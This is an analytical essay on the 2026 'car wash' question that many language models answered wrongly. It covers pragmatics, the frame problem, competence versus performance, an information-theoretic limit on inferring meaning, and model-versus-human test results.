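# What a language model's answer shows when it needs the full context

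## What people leave unsaid when they ask a question

In February 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular test of language models: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. Most of the leading models first answered "walk", according to *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kevin, who had put it to four chatbots. It then reached the discussion site Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

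People disagreed about whose mistake it was. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. Skeptics took the answer as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all, and defenders blamed the people asking for giving too little information. Sometimes, when someone spells out the missing fact and asks again, the model answers "drive". Both camps can cite this as support, defenders because the model could reason all along and lacked only a piece of information, and skeptics because a person had to do the hard part for it.

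What does a correct answer show when the model needed the full context to reach it? How much of the difficulty of researchers' tests for models comes from what is left unstated? How can researchers tell a model that reasons from one that follows cues?

A prompt is the text a person gives a model to respond to. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to compare models, and accuracy is the share of those questions a model answers correctly. A bare question, such as the car wash question as people actually typed it, is phrased as a person would naturally ask it and leaves out the obvious facts. The full-context version of a question states those facts or explains why they matter.

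### What the car wash question states and what it omits

The asker states a goal (a clean car), a distance (50 meters) and two options. Other versions of the question give 100 meters or 100 feet but have the same structure. The listener has to assume the rest, including at least that the car is with the asker, that it works, and that it must be at the wash to be washed. Further assumptions include that the wash is open, that the asker can drive, and that there is a road between the two places.

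Each of these facts could be false, and the answer would then change:

| What the listener adds | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The car is with the asker | The car may already be at the wash, and then walking is right |
| The car works | Driving is impossible, and walking alone leaves the car dirty |
| The car must be at the wash | Walking may do, for instance if the staff come out to clean cars at the customer's home |

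The requirement in the last row is the hidden constraint, the unstated fact that decides the right answer. The distance is a surface cue, a prominent detail that suggests an answer without regard to the goal. Here it suggests the opposite answer, because 50 meters sounds like a walk whatever the trip is for. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), a study of whether models account for hidden constraints, compares the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. The cue is a good guide for the coffee trip because only the person has to get there.

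The wording suggests where the car is, since somebody who offers driving as an option presumably has a car at hand, and the only car in the question is the dirty one. The wording gives no clue to the constraint itself, which the listener has to supply from what they know about car washes.

### Knowing, noticing and applying

To answer "drive" because of the constraint, a model must know that a car wash cleans only cars that are present, notice that this fact matters here, and apply it even though the short distance favors walking. It can fail at any of these steps.

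A model is unlikely to lack information about car washes, because people often write about them, but gaps are more plausible on other subjects. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests for help from people with few real options, describes a PhD student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may advise her to apply for an emergency visa. It could miss the ban because its training data ended before the ban began, or because it failed to use information that was in the data. The advice is equally useless in both cases and doesn't show which failure produced it.

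Wrong answers to the car wash question are usually attributed to a failure to notice that the car has to be there. Jo describes answers that treat the question as one about distance, estimate the walk at a minute or two, and never consider what needs to be at the destination. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes brainteasers of this type, suggests that models have learned from a vast number of examples that walking is sensible for most nearby places, and that this pattern determines the answer before the relevant knowledge becomes active. This is plausible, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model knew the relevant fact and failed to use it. Someone has to test for that knowledge separately, for example by asking the model outright whether a car must be at a car wash to get clean. There is also no obvious method for noticing the relevant fact, because the number of true facts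 about any errand is unlimited and nearly all of them are irrelevant. This difficulty is close to what AI researchers have long called the frame problem.

Failure to apply a fact looks stranger. Jo found answers that stated that the car needs to be at the wash but still recommended walking. One added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive." In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh and colleagues grade a model separately on whether it infers the person's situation and on whether the person could actually do what it recommends, so the scores can show a similar gap.

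Li and colleagues instead separate "knowledge" from "routing", and they look for both in the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Knowledge, in their sense, means that a simple classifier can predict from those numbers whether the constraint applies to the question. Routing means that this internal signal correlates with a shift in the model's preference between the two answers. Because their "knowledge" concerns the specific prompt and not just car washes in general, it includes part of what noticing means here. Their "routing" corresponds roughly to applying.

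A model can also answer "drive" without any of the three steps. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy scores don't distinguish a model that infers the constraint from one that favors the more cautious option for unrelated reasons.

### Why people leave so much out

The best-known account of this comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is usually a joint effort with some shared purpose. His cooperative principle asks each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the exchange. More specific maxims fall under it in four categories:

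- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Grice compares how much a speaker should say to how much a helper should hand over when someone is mending a car. If the job needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six. An asker who wrote that the car was in the driveway, had fuel and would have to be at the wash would be giving more than the listener needs. This can do harm, because hearers may look for a point in the extra information, as Grice notes. A listener who reads that the car starts might wonder about the battery. Grice called the rule against saying too much disputable, partly because the requirement to be relevant might already cover it, but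 either rule gives the asker a reason not to mention the fuel.

Listeners infer what a speaker leaves unsaid by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, A stands beside a car that will not move and tells B, "I am out of petrol." B replies that there is a garage round the corner. B doesn't mention opening hours, but the reply would be irrelevant unless B thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell. A can infer this from the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the setting, background knowledge, and the assumption that B has the same information and knows that A has it.

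The car wash question is similar to the garage example, but not identical. B means A to understand that the garage may be open. The person with the dirty car is not hinting that the car has to come along, and has probably never put the thought into words. Grice's maxims explain why the asker doesn't mention it, but the asker is taking it for granted rather than implying it.

The maxims also support the question's critics. A listener who assumes the speaker is being cooperative expects the question to have a point. This one has very little if the car is in the driveway, since hardly anybody needs advice on whether to bring a car to a car wash, but it would have a point if the car were already there. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post about the episode, instead argues from the same maxims that the listener should assume ordinary circumstances when the speaker mentions no unusual ones. Here, that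 means assuming that the user is with the car, that it is drivable, and that the user wants it washed at the nearby car wash. The blog post's argument seems stronger, because a listener who suspected a complication would mention it or ask about it, and an answer that recommends walking because the distance is short does neither.

### Common ground

In the study of language, common ground is the information that the people in a conversation take for granted as shared. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought the idea into the analysis of everyday conversation in 1978, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. His *Common Ground* (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that, and so on.

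The extra layers matter because two people can have the same information and still be unable to rely on it when they talk to each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither has reason to think the other knows. If she emails them jointly instead, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can ask Barney where the three of them should eat without explaining who the third person is.

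A fact can also enter the common ground without anyone announcing it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Even if Bob did not know she had a sister, he accepts that she does, since Alice can be expected to know. Philosophers call this accommodation. Similarly, a stranger who hears an asker say "my car" accepts without question that the asker owns a car.

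Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties take different things for granted. For example, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?" Bob notices the mismatch at once and can correct it. Anyone who reads the reply "walk" can do the same, because that reply would suit an errand on which only the person has to arrive. Someone who asks about a visa or a medicine because they don't know the answer is less able to notice a mismatch.

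Stalnaker defines common ground through beliefs, so it is unclear whether a program can share it. But on his account, individual speakers presuppose things based on what they themselves believe is shared. People can therefore presuppose a great deal, and leave it unsaid, when they question a program, whatever the program believes.

### Omissions a listener can fill and omissions nobody can

Any competent listener can work out that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, even if the speaker doesn't say so. But some omissions are impossible for even the most intelligent listener to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a pink marble in the author's pocket, which is part of the situation in which a conversation takes place but isn't common ground until the author reveals it. Ordinary sentences often leave out smaller pieces of information that the listener needs. "She did it" makes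 little sense until the listener knows who "she" is and what "it" was. Grice's sentence "He is in the grip of a vice" leaves open who the man is, when the sentence was spoken, and whether he has a bad habit or has caught part of his body in a tool.

A question is underspecified when nobody can tell which answer is intended without further context. The car wash question is not underspecified on any ordinary reading, but a small change can make it more so. *The Car Wash Test* describes a version from Reddit that gives the distance from the asker's house and the choice between walking and driving, but doesn't mention wanting to wash a car. Most people would probably still guess that the asker wants to wash one. But the asker might work at the car wash or be meeting a friend there, and then walking would be sensible.

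Whether a listener can fill a gap also depends on what the listener knows. One message in *HearsayBench* comes from a girl who watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. A reader who knows that Afghanistan bars girls over twelve from secondary school can work out what she has left unsaid, but a reader unaware of the rule may think she is ill. To address this problem, Iranmanesh and colleagues required that a message never state the constraint outright (opacity) but that a reader from the region could still recover it (sufficiency). They checked sufficiency on a sample of messages by showing people from the region each message by itself and asking who they thought was writing, before revealing the intended situation. They also looked for evidence in the wording, such as an elaborate workaround for a simple problem, which can be a sign that the obvious solution is unavailable to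 the person asking.

Someone who spells out that the car has to be at the wash is telling the model something it could have inferred, so its earlier wrong answer is still a failure. But a question about "she" has no determinate answer until someone explains who she is, so a wrong guess before then is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question will report both wrong answers as errors.

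A listener who lacks context can always ask for it, and some people on social media thought the models should have asked why the person was going to the car wash. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly", while his colleague Marina Danilevsky observed that users also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions. How annoying a question is depends largely on what information is missing. A person who has just said they want to wash their car has good reason to resent being asked why they are going, but someone who writes only "She did it" has to expect a question back.

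## What an answer given with full context can prove

Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. They may know nothing about gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To separate these explanations, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in midair. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so they apparently knew something about gravity that their ordinary behavior didn't reveal. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses this case to explain a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity of a person, animal or machine, and performance is how it behaves on a particular occasion.

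People who defend the models that answered "walk" implicitly rely on this distinction. Their critics can appeal to the idea, from early AI research, that finding the relevant fact is the hard part of everyday reasoning.

### The argument from hidden competence

The defenders' argument has four steps:

1. A wrong answer shows that an ability is missing only if nothing else explains the error.
2. People who answer everyday questions usually know things about the asker and the situation that a model, given one line of text, does not.
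3. Writing those things into the prompt puts the model in the position people are in, and leaves the reasoning to the model.
4. A model that then answers correctly had the ability all along, and the bare question hid it.

Researchers widely accept step 1. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) studied 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using pairs of tests that target the same ability but make different demands. For grammar, they asked a model in words which of two sentences was more correct, and separately checked which sentence the model's own probabilities favored. Models generally did better on the direct check, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. Hu and Frank stress that a test can be less demanding without being easier. For example, larger numbers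 make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the same sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

One of Hu and Frank's results fits the defenders' case less well. Some of their problems had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a coat is $10 cheaper than a chair and the two add up to $13, so the coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, and on these problems Hu and Frank found no statistically significant link between a model's size and how much the extra demands hurt its performance. The car wash question also has a tempting wrong answer, and it gives the model two options to choose between, so trouble producing an answer is unlikely to explain a mistake.

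Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, coined the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always reveals a missing ability. Other possible causes they list include missing context, interference from a competing process, and too little room to work the problem out, as when a student fails a sum in their head but solves it with pen and paper. Lack of room may matter for the car wash question. Chris Hay of IBM said the models that fail it are typically smaller or run without "thinking", the setting that lets a model write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures are both "defeasible evidence", which further evidence can overturn. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same position on any single test.

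Step 2 is true of only some facts. A neighbor may know where the asker's car is, but a model doesn't have that information. However, the models' training data includes plenty about car washes, and the people who laughed at "walk" online had only the same line of text to work from.

Step 3 is the weakest. The psychologists changed how the babies could respond without telling them that objects fall, and Hu and Frank changed how the models could respond without telling them which sentence was grammatical. Writing the hidden constraint into the prompt, however, changes the content of the test. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability that the researcher wants to measure. Noticing that the car has to come along is independent of the ability to follow a stated requirement, but not of practical common sense, which is what most people took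 the question to be about.

Failure with the full context is more informative than failure without it. Firestone describes a chimpanzee named Nim, whom researchers taught sign language because chimpanzees might be able to learn language but lack the vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so it is safer to conclude that he lacked the ability itself. IBM describes a comparable failure by language models on a question about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The question includes every relevant fact, and the solution is to turn the cup over. The models said it was impossible to drink from the cup, and ChatGPT still called it unusable after seeing a photo.

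### The argument from relevance

The critics' argument also has four steps:

1. An unlimited number of facts could bear on an everyday plan, and almost none of them do.
2. Nobody can check them all, so a competent reasoner has to pick out the few that matter without being told.
3. Whoever writes the deciding fact into the prompt has already picked it out.
4. A correct answer then shows only that the model can finish the job from there.

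Steps 1 and 2 grew out of the frame problem. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to prove in formal logic that a plan would work. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. The proof failed until they added the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* properties that could change, they might need *mn* statements about what stays the same, or up to 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 properties.

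This narrow version of the problem is largely solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Logicians developed systems that assume nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. A broader difficulty remains, and McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed part of it. The call could fail because someone has torn out the page, the caller is blind, the phone system is down, or for endless other reasons, and no program can contain a separate exception for each one.

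*Cognitive Wheels* (1984), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates the broader problem with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't realize that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while the robot is still proving irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. A third robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb explodes while it is still listing consequences to ignore.

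R1's mistake resembles the car wash mistake because in both, the planner overlooks what will or won't travel along. Dennett calls a being that lights a match to look into a fuel tank stupid rather than ignorant. Likewise, a model that knows how car washes work and still says "walk" isn't ignorant, so telling it a fact about car washes doesn't address the cause of its mistake.

McCarthy and Hayes also describe a program that matches the critics' view of the full-context version. They split intelligence into a part that represents the facts and a part that uses them to find a solution. Their "Missouri program", named for the motto "Show me", has only the first part. It checks the steps of a person's argument and acts if they are sound, but it never looks for an argument itself. A model that receives the deciding fact and an explanation of why it matters has only slightly more to do.

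In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet similarly objects to judging machines by their skill, because enough built-in knowledge or training can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks while leaving it almost unable to generalize. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Skill that comes from knowledge the developers put in is evidence of the developers' intelligence. Someone who writes the deciding fact into a prompt is in a similar position to those developers, on a smaller scale. The comparison is loose, because Chollet's definition concerns learning across many tasks and not one answer. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it.

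The frame problem describes a task that any reasoner faces, but it doesn't prove that language models must fail at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that much of the problem's philosophical force depends on the assumption that minds store knowledge as sentence-like statements and draw inferences from them. Language models don't search through a list of statements, and we need experiments to measure how well they pick out what is relevant.

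### Replies on both sides

The defenders can answer that informing someone is different from reasoning for them. McCarthy made this point in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), where he distinguished telling a robot a relevant fact from improving its design, and noted that the informant may understand very little about how the robot works. Similarly, a neighbor who mentions that a road is closed hasn't planned the detour. This is a good reply when the fact is new, but a poor one when it is already known, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, because the neighbor then contributes only the judgment that the fact matters.

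Another reply comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, but still won't draw the conclusion without a fourth premise connecting the first three to it, and so on forever. McCarthy, discussing a later version by Douglas Hofstadter, says Achilles should have replied that he uses the rule because of how he is built. Likewise, however much a person writes into the prompt, the model has to take the step from premises to answer itself, so a correct answer shows some ability unless the prompt states the answer outright.

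But the regress supports the critics' case at least as much. If no listener can receive every premise, listeners always have to supply some themselves, so a question isn't unfair simply because it leaves some out. The bare question leaves out about as much as people normally do.

The defenders can also point out that people overlook obvious things. Dennett admits that even very intelligent people do this, for example when they carry a piano halfway up the stairs before discovering that it won't fit. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons of AI systems with people and animals. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers may dismiss people's errors as slips while counting a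 model's errors against it. This is a reason to give people the same test, but it doesn't explain how people usually find the relevant fact. That is why the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that appeals to human limitations left the frame problem unsolved.

Step 3 of the critics' argument also depends on how the context was written. If the asker pastes in fifty true statements about their day, their car and the neighborhood, and only one of them decides the answer, the model has the full context but still has to find the relevant statement. The critics' objection therefore applies only when someone has already picked out the relevant facts. People usually do this when they add context after a wrong answer, because they already know what went wrong.

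On balance, the critics have the better argument about constraints that everyone knows, and the defenders about facts particular to the asker. A correct answer given with the full context proves that the model can apply a constraint once somebody has stated it, which some models can't do. But someone seeking advice about a visa often doesn't know which fact matters, so they can't include it in the prompt.

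### Three things that added context can do

Added context can supply a fact that changes the right answer and that could not be inferred from the original question, such as "My car is already at the car wash."

The added context can also point to a fact that the model already has. Any current model has the fact that a car must be at the car wash to get clean, but stating it in the prompt makes it stand out. If the answer then improves, the model could apply the fact but had not picked it out as relevant.

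Full context can also give away the answer. "If you walk, the car will stay dirty" rules out walking, so a model can choose the other option without reasoning about car washes. When there are only two options, almost any explanation of why the constraint matters comes close to ruling one out.

The same sentence can supply a new fact to one model and only point to a fact that another model learned in training. For example, a sentence about a recent travel ban supplies a new fact only if the model's training data didn't cover the ban.

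### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher gives a model many questions like the car wash question, each with two options, in four versions:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Bare question | 40% |
| Bare question plus an irrelevant clause of equal length | 45% |
| Deciding fact stated | 60% |
| Deciding fact stated, with why it matters | 90% |

The 5-point difference between the first two versions measures the effect of adding any words at all, provided the clause is irrelevant and reads as naturally as the informative ones. With separate samples of only 100 questions for each version, though, the standard error of this difference is about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. Some researchers have included a matched clause of this kind in real experiments. Without one, the researcher would attribute the full 20-point difference between the bare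 question and the version that states the fact to the fact itself.

Stating the fact in the question raises the model's score by 15 points more than adding an irrelevant clause does. This gain combines the effects of supplying the fact and pointing to its relevance, because readers tend to assume that a fact in a question is there for a reason. If the model already knew every fact when asked separately, all 15 points come from pointing.

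Explaining why the fact matters adds another 30 points. The percentages don't show whether the explanations gave the model a connection it had missed or simply named the right option. A critic would credit the prompt writer with these points, which assumes the explanations did the former. The model still gets 10% of questions wrong with everything written out, which may be because it fails to apply a stated fact or because the answer key has errors.

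The explanation accounts for 30 of the 45 points gained over the irrelevant clause, or two thirds. But the share depends on the scale. Hu and Frank measured most of their gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, the explanation's step from 60% to 90% makes up about three quarters of the gain. The percentages also show only net changes. A net gain of 15 points could mean that 20% of the answers became right and 5% became wrong.

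A model that scores 40% on two-option questions is doing worse than the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the surface cue leads it to the wrong option. An added sentence that only weakened the cue's effect could raise the score to 50% without any reasoning by the model. If the right answer is always "drive", a sentence that makes the model more likely to choose it for any reason will raise the score further. To rule this out, the researcher also needs questions in which the constraint doesn't apply and "walk" is correct.

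### A limit on what the wording alone can convey

A theorem published in August 2026 bears on the case in which context supplies a missing fact. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often a listener who has only the words can recover what the speaker meant. They model communication with a meaning M, an utterance U and a context C, which covers everything other than the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. A function g turns the utterance into a representation, such as the numbers inside a language model, and a decoder f turns the representation into a guess. Let K be the number of possible meanings and p the probability that the guess is exactly right. For every g, the best possible decoder satisfies

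sup_f p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(K − 1)

where

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so four equally likely meanings give 2 bits. H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second equation splits the remaining uncertainty into a part that persists with the context, H(M | U, C), and a part that the context would remove, I(M; C | U). Because p appears on both sides of the inequality, the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies it. The formula needs at least three possible meanings, since log(1) is zero.

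The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. By this inequality, a listener's uncertainty about the meaning is at most the uncertainty about whether their guess is right plus, when the guess is wrong, the uncertainty about which of the other K − 1 meanings is correct. A representation computed from the utterance also can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. The bound follows from these two facts, so it holds for any system, however much text it was trained on.

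In a toy example, a couple leave each other notes about four equally common errands. Half the notes name the errand. The other half say "the usual", which means a different errand on each of four equally common days. Someone who knows the day always understands the note, so H(M | U, C) is 0. Someone who doesn't know the day has no uncertainty about half the notes and 2 bits about the rest, so H(M | U) averages 1 bit, all of which the context would remove. With K = 4, log(K − 1) is about 1.585, and the largest accuracy p that the formula allows is about 0.81. This bound is correct but loose, because the best real strategy is to read the named errands and guess the rest, which is right 62.5% of the time (50% plus a quarter of the other 50%). If every note said "the usual", the bound would be exactly 25%, the same as guessing.

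Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on six artificial languages with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances, built on the same principle as the notes. Each language mixed utterances that determined the meaning on their own with utterances that were useless without the context, in proportions that varied by language. They trained small neural networks to guess the meaning from the utterance alone. Accuracy rose as the utterances became more informative and stayed below the ceiling in every language.

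Cheng and Cotterell ran their natural-language test on Mandarin, in which speakers can drop a pronoun that is clear from the situation. The data were 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles. Each had one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. Cheng and Cotterell trained decoders on a sample of these utterances to identify the pronoun from the internal activations of six models with between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Three of the models had also been trained on images. No decoder exceeded the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. Nor did any do much better than a baseline that uses the stated pronoun if there is one and otherwise defaults to "I", which was right 85% of the time. Since that baseline gets every stated pronoun right, it must get only about a quarter of the dropped ones right.

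Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms of utterance, the 12 pronouns and the gap, so their estimate of the Mandarin ceiling appears to ignore clues in the rest of the sentence. A listener who used those clues well could in principle exceed the estimate without contradicting the theorem.

The color test uses a second theorem, for meanings that vary continuously. A guess counts as correct if it falls within a distance ε of the meaning. The proof uses as many reference points as will fit at least 2ε apart, assigns each meaning to the nearest one, and applies the original argument to guessing the right point. In the data, a speaker used phrases such as "Darkish red" to describe one of three color chips to a partner who could see all three. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the partner chose correctly, and had decoders estimate the color from the description alone.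 With ε = 0.2, the predicted ceiling was 0.70, and every model stayed below it.

This second proof wrongly assumes that a guess close to the meaning always shares its nearest reference point. The assumption fails near the boundary between two points. For example, let the reference points be the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, and let ε = 0.5. There are four equally likely meanings just off the center, one toward each corner, and the utterance gives no clue which is intended. Guessing the center is then always close enough, but the formula gives a ceiling of 25%. The color result is therefore better treated as an observation about these models than as confirmation of a proven limit. The first theorem doesn't depend on this assumption.

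The limit matters very little for a question like the one about the car wash, because the wording leaves hardly any doubt about what the asker means. If 95% of the people who type it have a dirty car at home, a listener who assumes so will be right 95% of the time. The limit matters much more for "She did it", or for the version of the car wash question that never mentions washing a car. Writing the missing facts into the prompt makes them part of the utterance, which raises the limit.

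The theorem places no limit on the information a decoder can already have. A decoder that contained every published fact about car washes would lack only the details of the asker's situation. The sentence "A car has to be at the car wash to get clean" would remove none of its uncertainty. When that sentence changes a model's answer from "walk" to "drive", it adds no information the model lacked, so the improvement shows how far the model was from fully using the information it had.

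## One-line questions put to many models and to people

The simplest way to test how models handle a missing fact is to ask many of them a short everyday question and count the right answers. Opper, a company whose software connects developers to many models, did this with the car wash question in February 2026. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk".

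Opper sent the question alone, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually place before a user's message). Each model had to pick "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, so it couldn't ask where the car was or answer that it depends.

### Ten more tries

Opper then put the question to every model ten more times, with no memory of earlier answers.

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Which models |
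|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | Including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

In the repeated runs, the models gave 106 right answers out of 530, or 20%, compared with 21% on the first pass. Wunderlich describes the repeat results as worse because only 5 of the 11 models that had passed at first were right every time. The repeats mainly show how unevenly the right answers are spread across models, since those five gave nearly half of them.

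Some individual models' results changed a lot between the first pass and the ten repeat runs. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, answered correctly on the first pass but in none of the ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 answered wrongly at first and then correctly in six. A screenshot of one reply is therefore weak evidence about the model that produced it, though many people encountered the car wash question that way.

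Ten tries per model is also a small sample. A model that answers "drive" one time in ten has about a 35% chance of answering "walk" ten times in a row, so some of the 33 models with no right answers might have given a few in a hundred tries. The data therefore don't support Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to them. The list also appears to include Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, the second time under a European label. One entry scored 4 and the other 2, which gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance.

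A perfect score doesn't prove that a model took into account that the car has to be there. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right all ten times, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model from a more powerful line, was right only four times. Flash Lite may have taken this into account, or it may simply tend to answer "drive" when a question mentions a car. Opper's results don't show which explanation is right, because Opper asked no question to which "walk" was the right answer.

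Sonar's first answer, "drive," was right, but for a reason unrelated to the constraint. Its argument was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking 50 meters pollutes more than driving. All ten repeats gave the same argument but concluded "walk."

### The same question put to 10,000 people

Many people responded to the car wash test by saying humans would fail it too. To check, Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, to put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people. Of the people asked, 71.5% chose "drive".

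Wunderlich says the participants came through Rapidata's platform, but doesn't give their countries or languages or say whether anyone checked that they were paying attention. With 10,000 answers, the sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the main uncertainty is who the participants were and how carefully they read. Wunderlich says they had "two buttons and no time to think". If a fifth of them pressed a button at random, they would account for 10 of the 28.5 percentage points for "walk", and about 77% of the others would have chosen "drive". Some participants may also have already seen the question and its answer online.

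According to Wunderlich, people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The ten-run scores give 46, because seven models were right at least eight times. Wunderlich also considers GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the 71.5% who were right might be right every time and the rest wrong every time. In that case, no individual would be as erratic as GPT-5. This would be hard to test, because people remember a question they have just answered.

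In Opper's poll, about 2,850 people chose the wrong option on the car wash question, which contradicts the common claim that everybody gets such questions right. *BrainBench*, for example, opens with a near copy of the question, about returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and asserts that every human immediately sees the answer.

### Whether the question is too odd to count

Grice's maxims give listeners a reason to look for a reading in which the asker has a real choice. The car might already be at the wash, or the asker might only want to check the line. On either reading, the models that answered "walk" were right. The rental car question is odd in the same way, because this kind of trick question works only if it offers an option that defeats the asker's purpose.

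The poll counts against this objection. Most people chose "drive", so they apparently read the question in the ordinary way even though it is odd. Other readings may explain why some people chose "walk", but they don't explain well why 33 models chose it ten times out of ten, because those models would have had to adopt a reading every time that most people didn't.

The models' stated reasons also count against the idea that they took the car to be at the wash already. Opper published these reasons, including fifty from five older Claude models that always answered "walk" (3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4). All fifty mention the short distance, and none states outright that the car is already at the wash. Six of the ten from Claude 3.7 Sonnet include the objection that the car would get dirty on the way, which makes sense only if the car is somewhere else. In several,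 the asker walks over and drives the clean car home, with no explanation of how the car got there.

Eight of the fifty fit the objection, because they treat the walk as a preliminary trip to pay or look around. Five of the eight came from Claude Opus 4.1, which in one case added the condition "if the question is about how to get there initially". So the objection may excuse a few of these answers, but probably not most. Even this is uncertain, because a model's written reason may not be what led to its answer. Sonar, for example, gave the same reason for opposite answers.

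A model's answer can also mention the oddity and still be correct. In a later Opper run, one model's answer included the point that walking would make sense if someone else were bringing the car, but still recommended taking the car.

Opper's test doesn't show what caused the "walk" answers, even if most of them are mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose "walk". It seems to have noticed the constraint but failed to apply it. Most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasons never mention that the car has to be there, which looks more like a failure to notice the constraint. Like *BrainBench*, Wunderlich blames the errors on a learned association between short distances and walking, and suggests that adding context to the prompt could help. That is plausible, but Opper's results can't confirm it because the prompt was the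 same throughout.

### A hundred questions of the same kind

A single question can't show whether a model has trouble with hidden constraints in general or only with car washes. Yuzhe Tang designed *BrainBench* to test more broadly, with 100 questions in 20 categories of five. One category, "implicit physical constraint", has questions similar to the car wash one. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the asker wonders whether to walk or sail. Another category is about broken devices, and one of its questions is whether to google a fix for an internet connection that is down.

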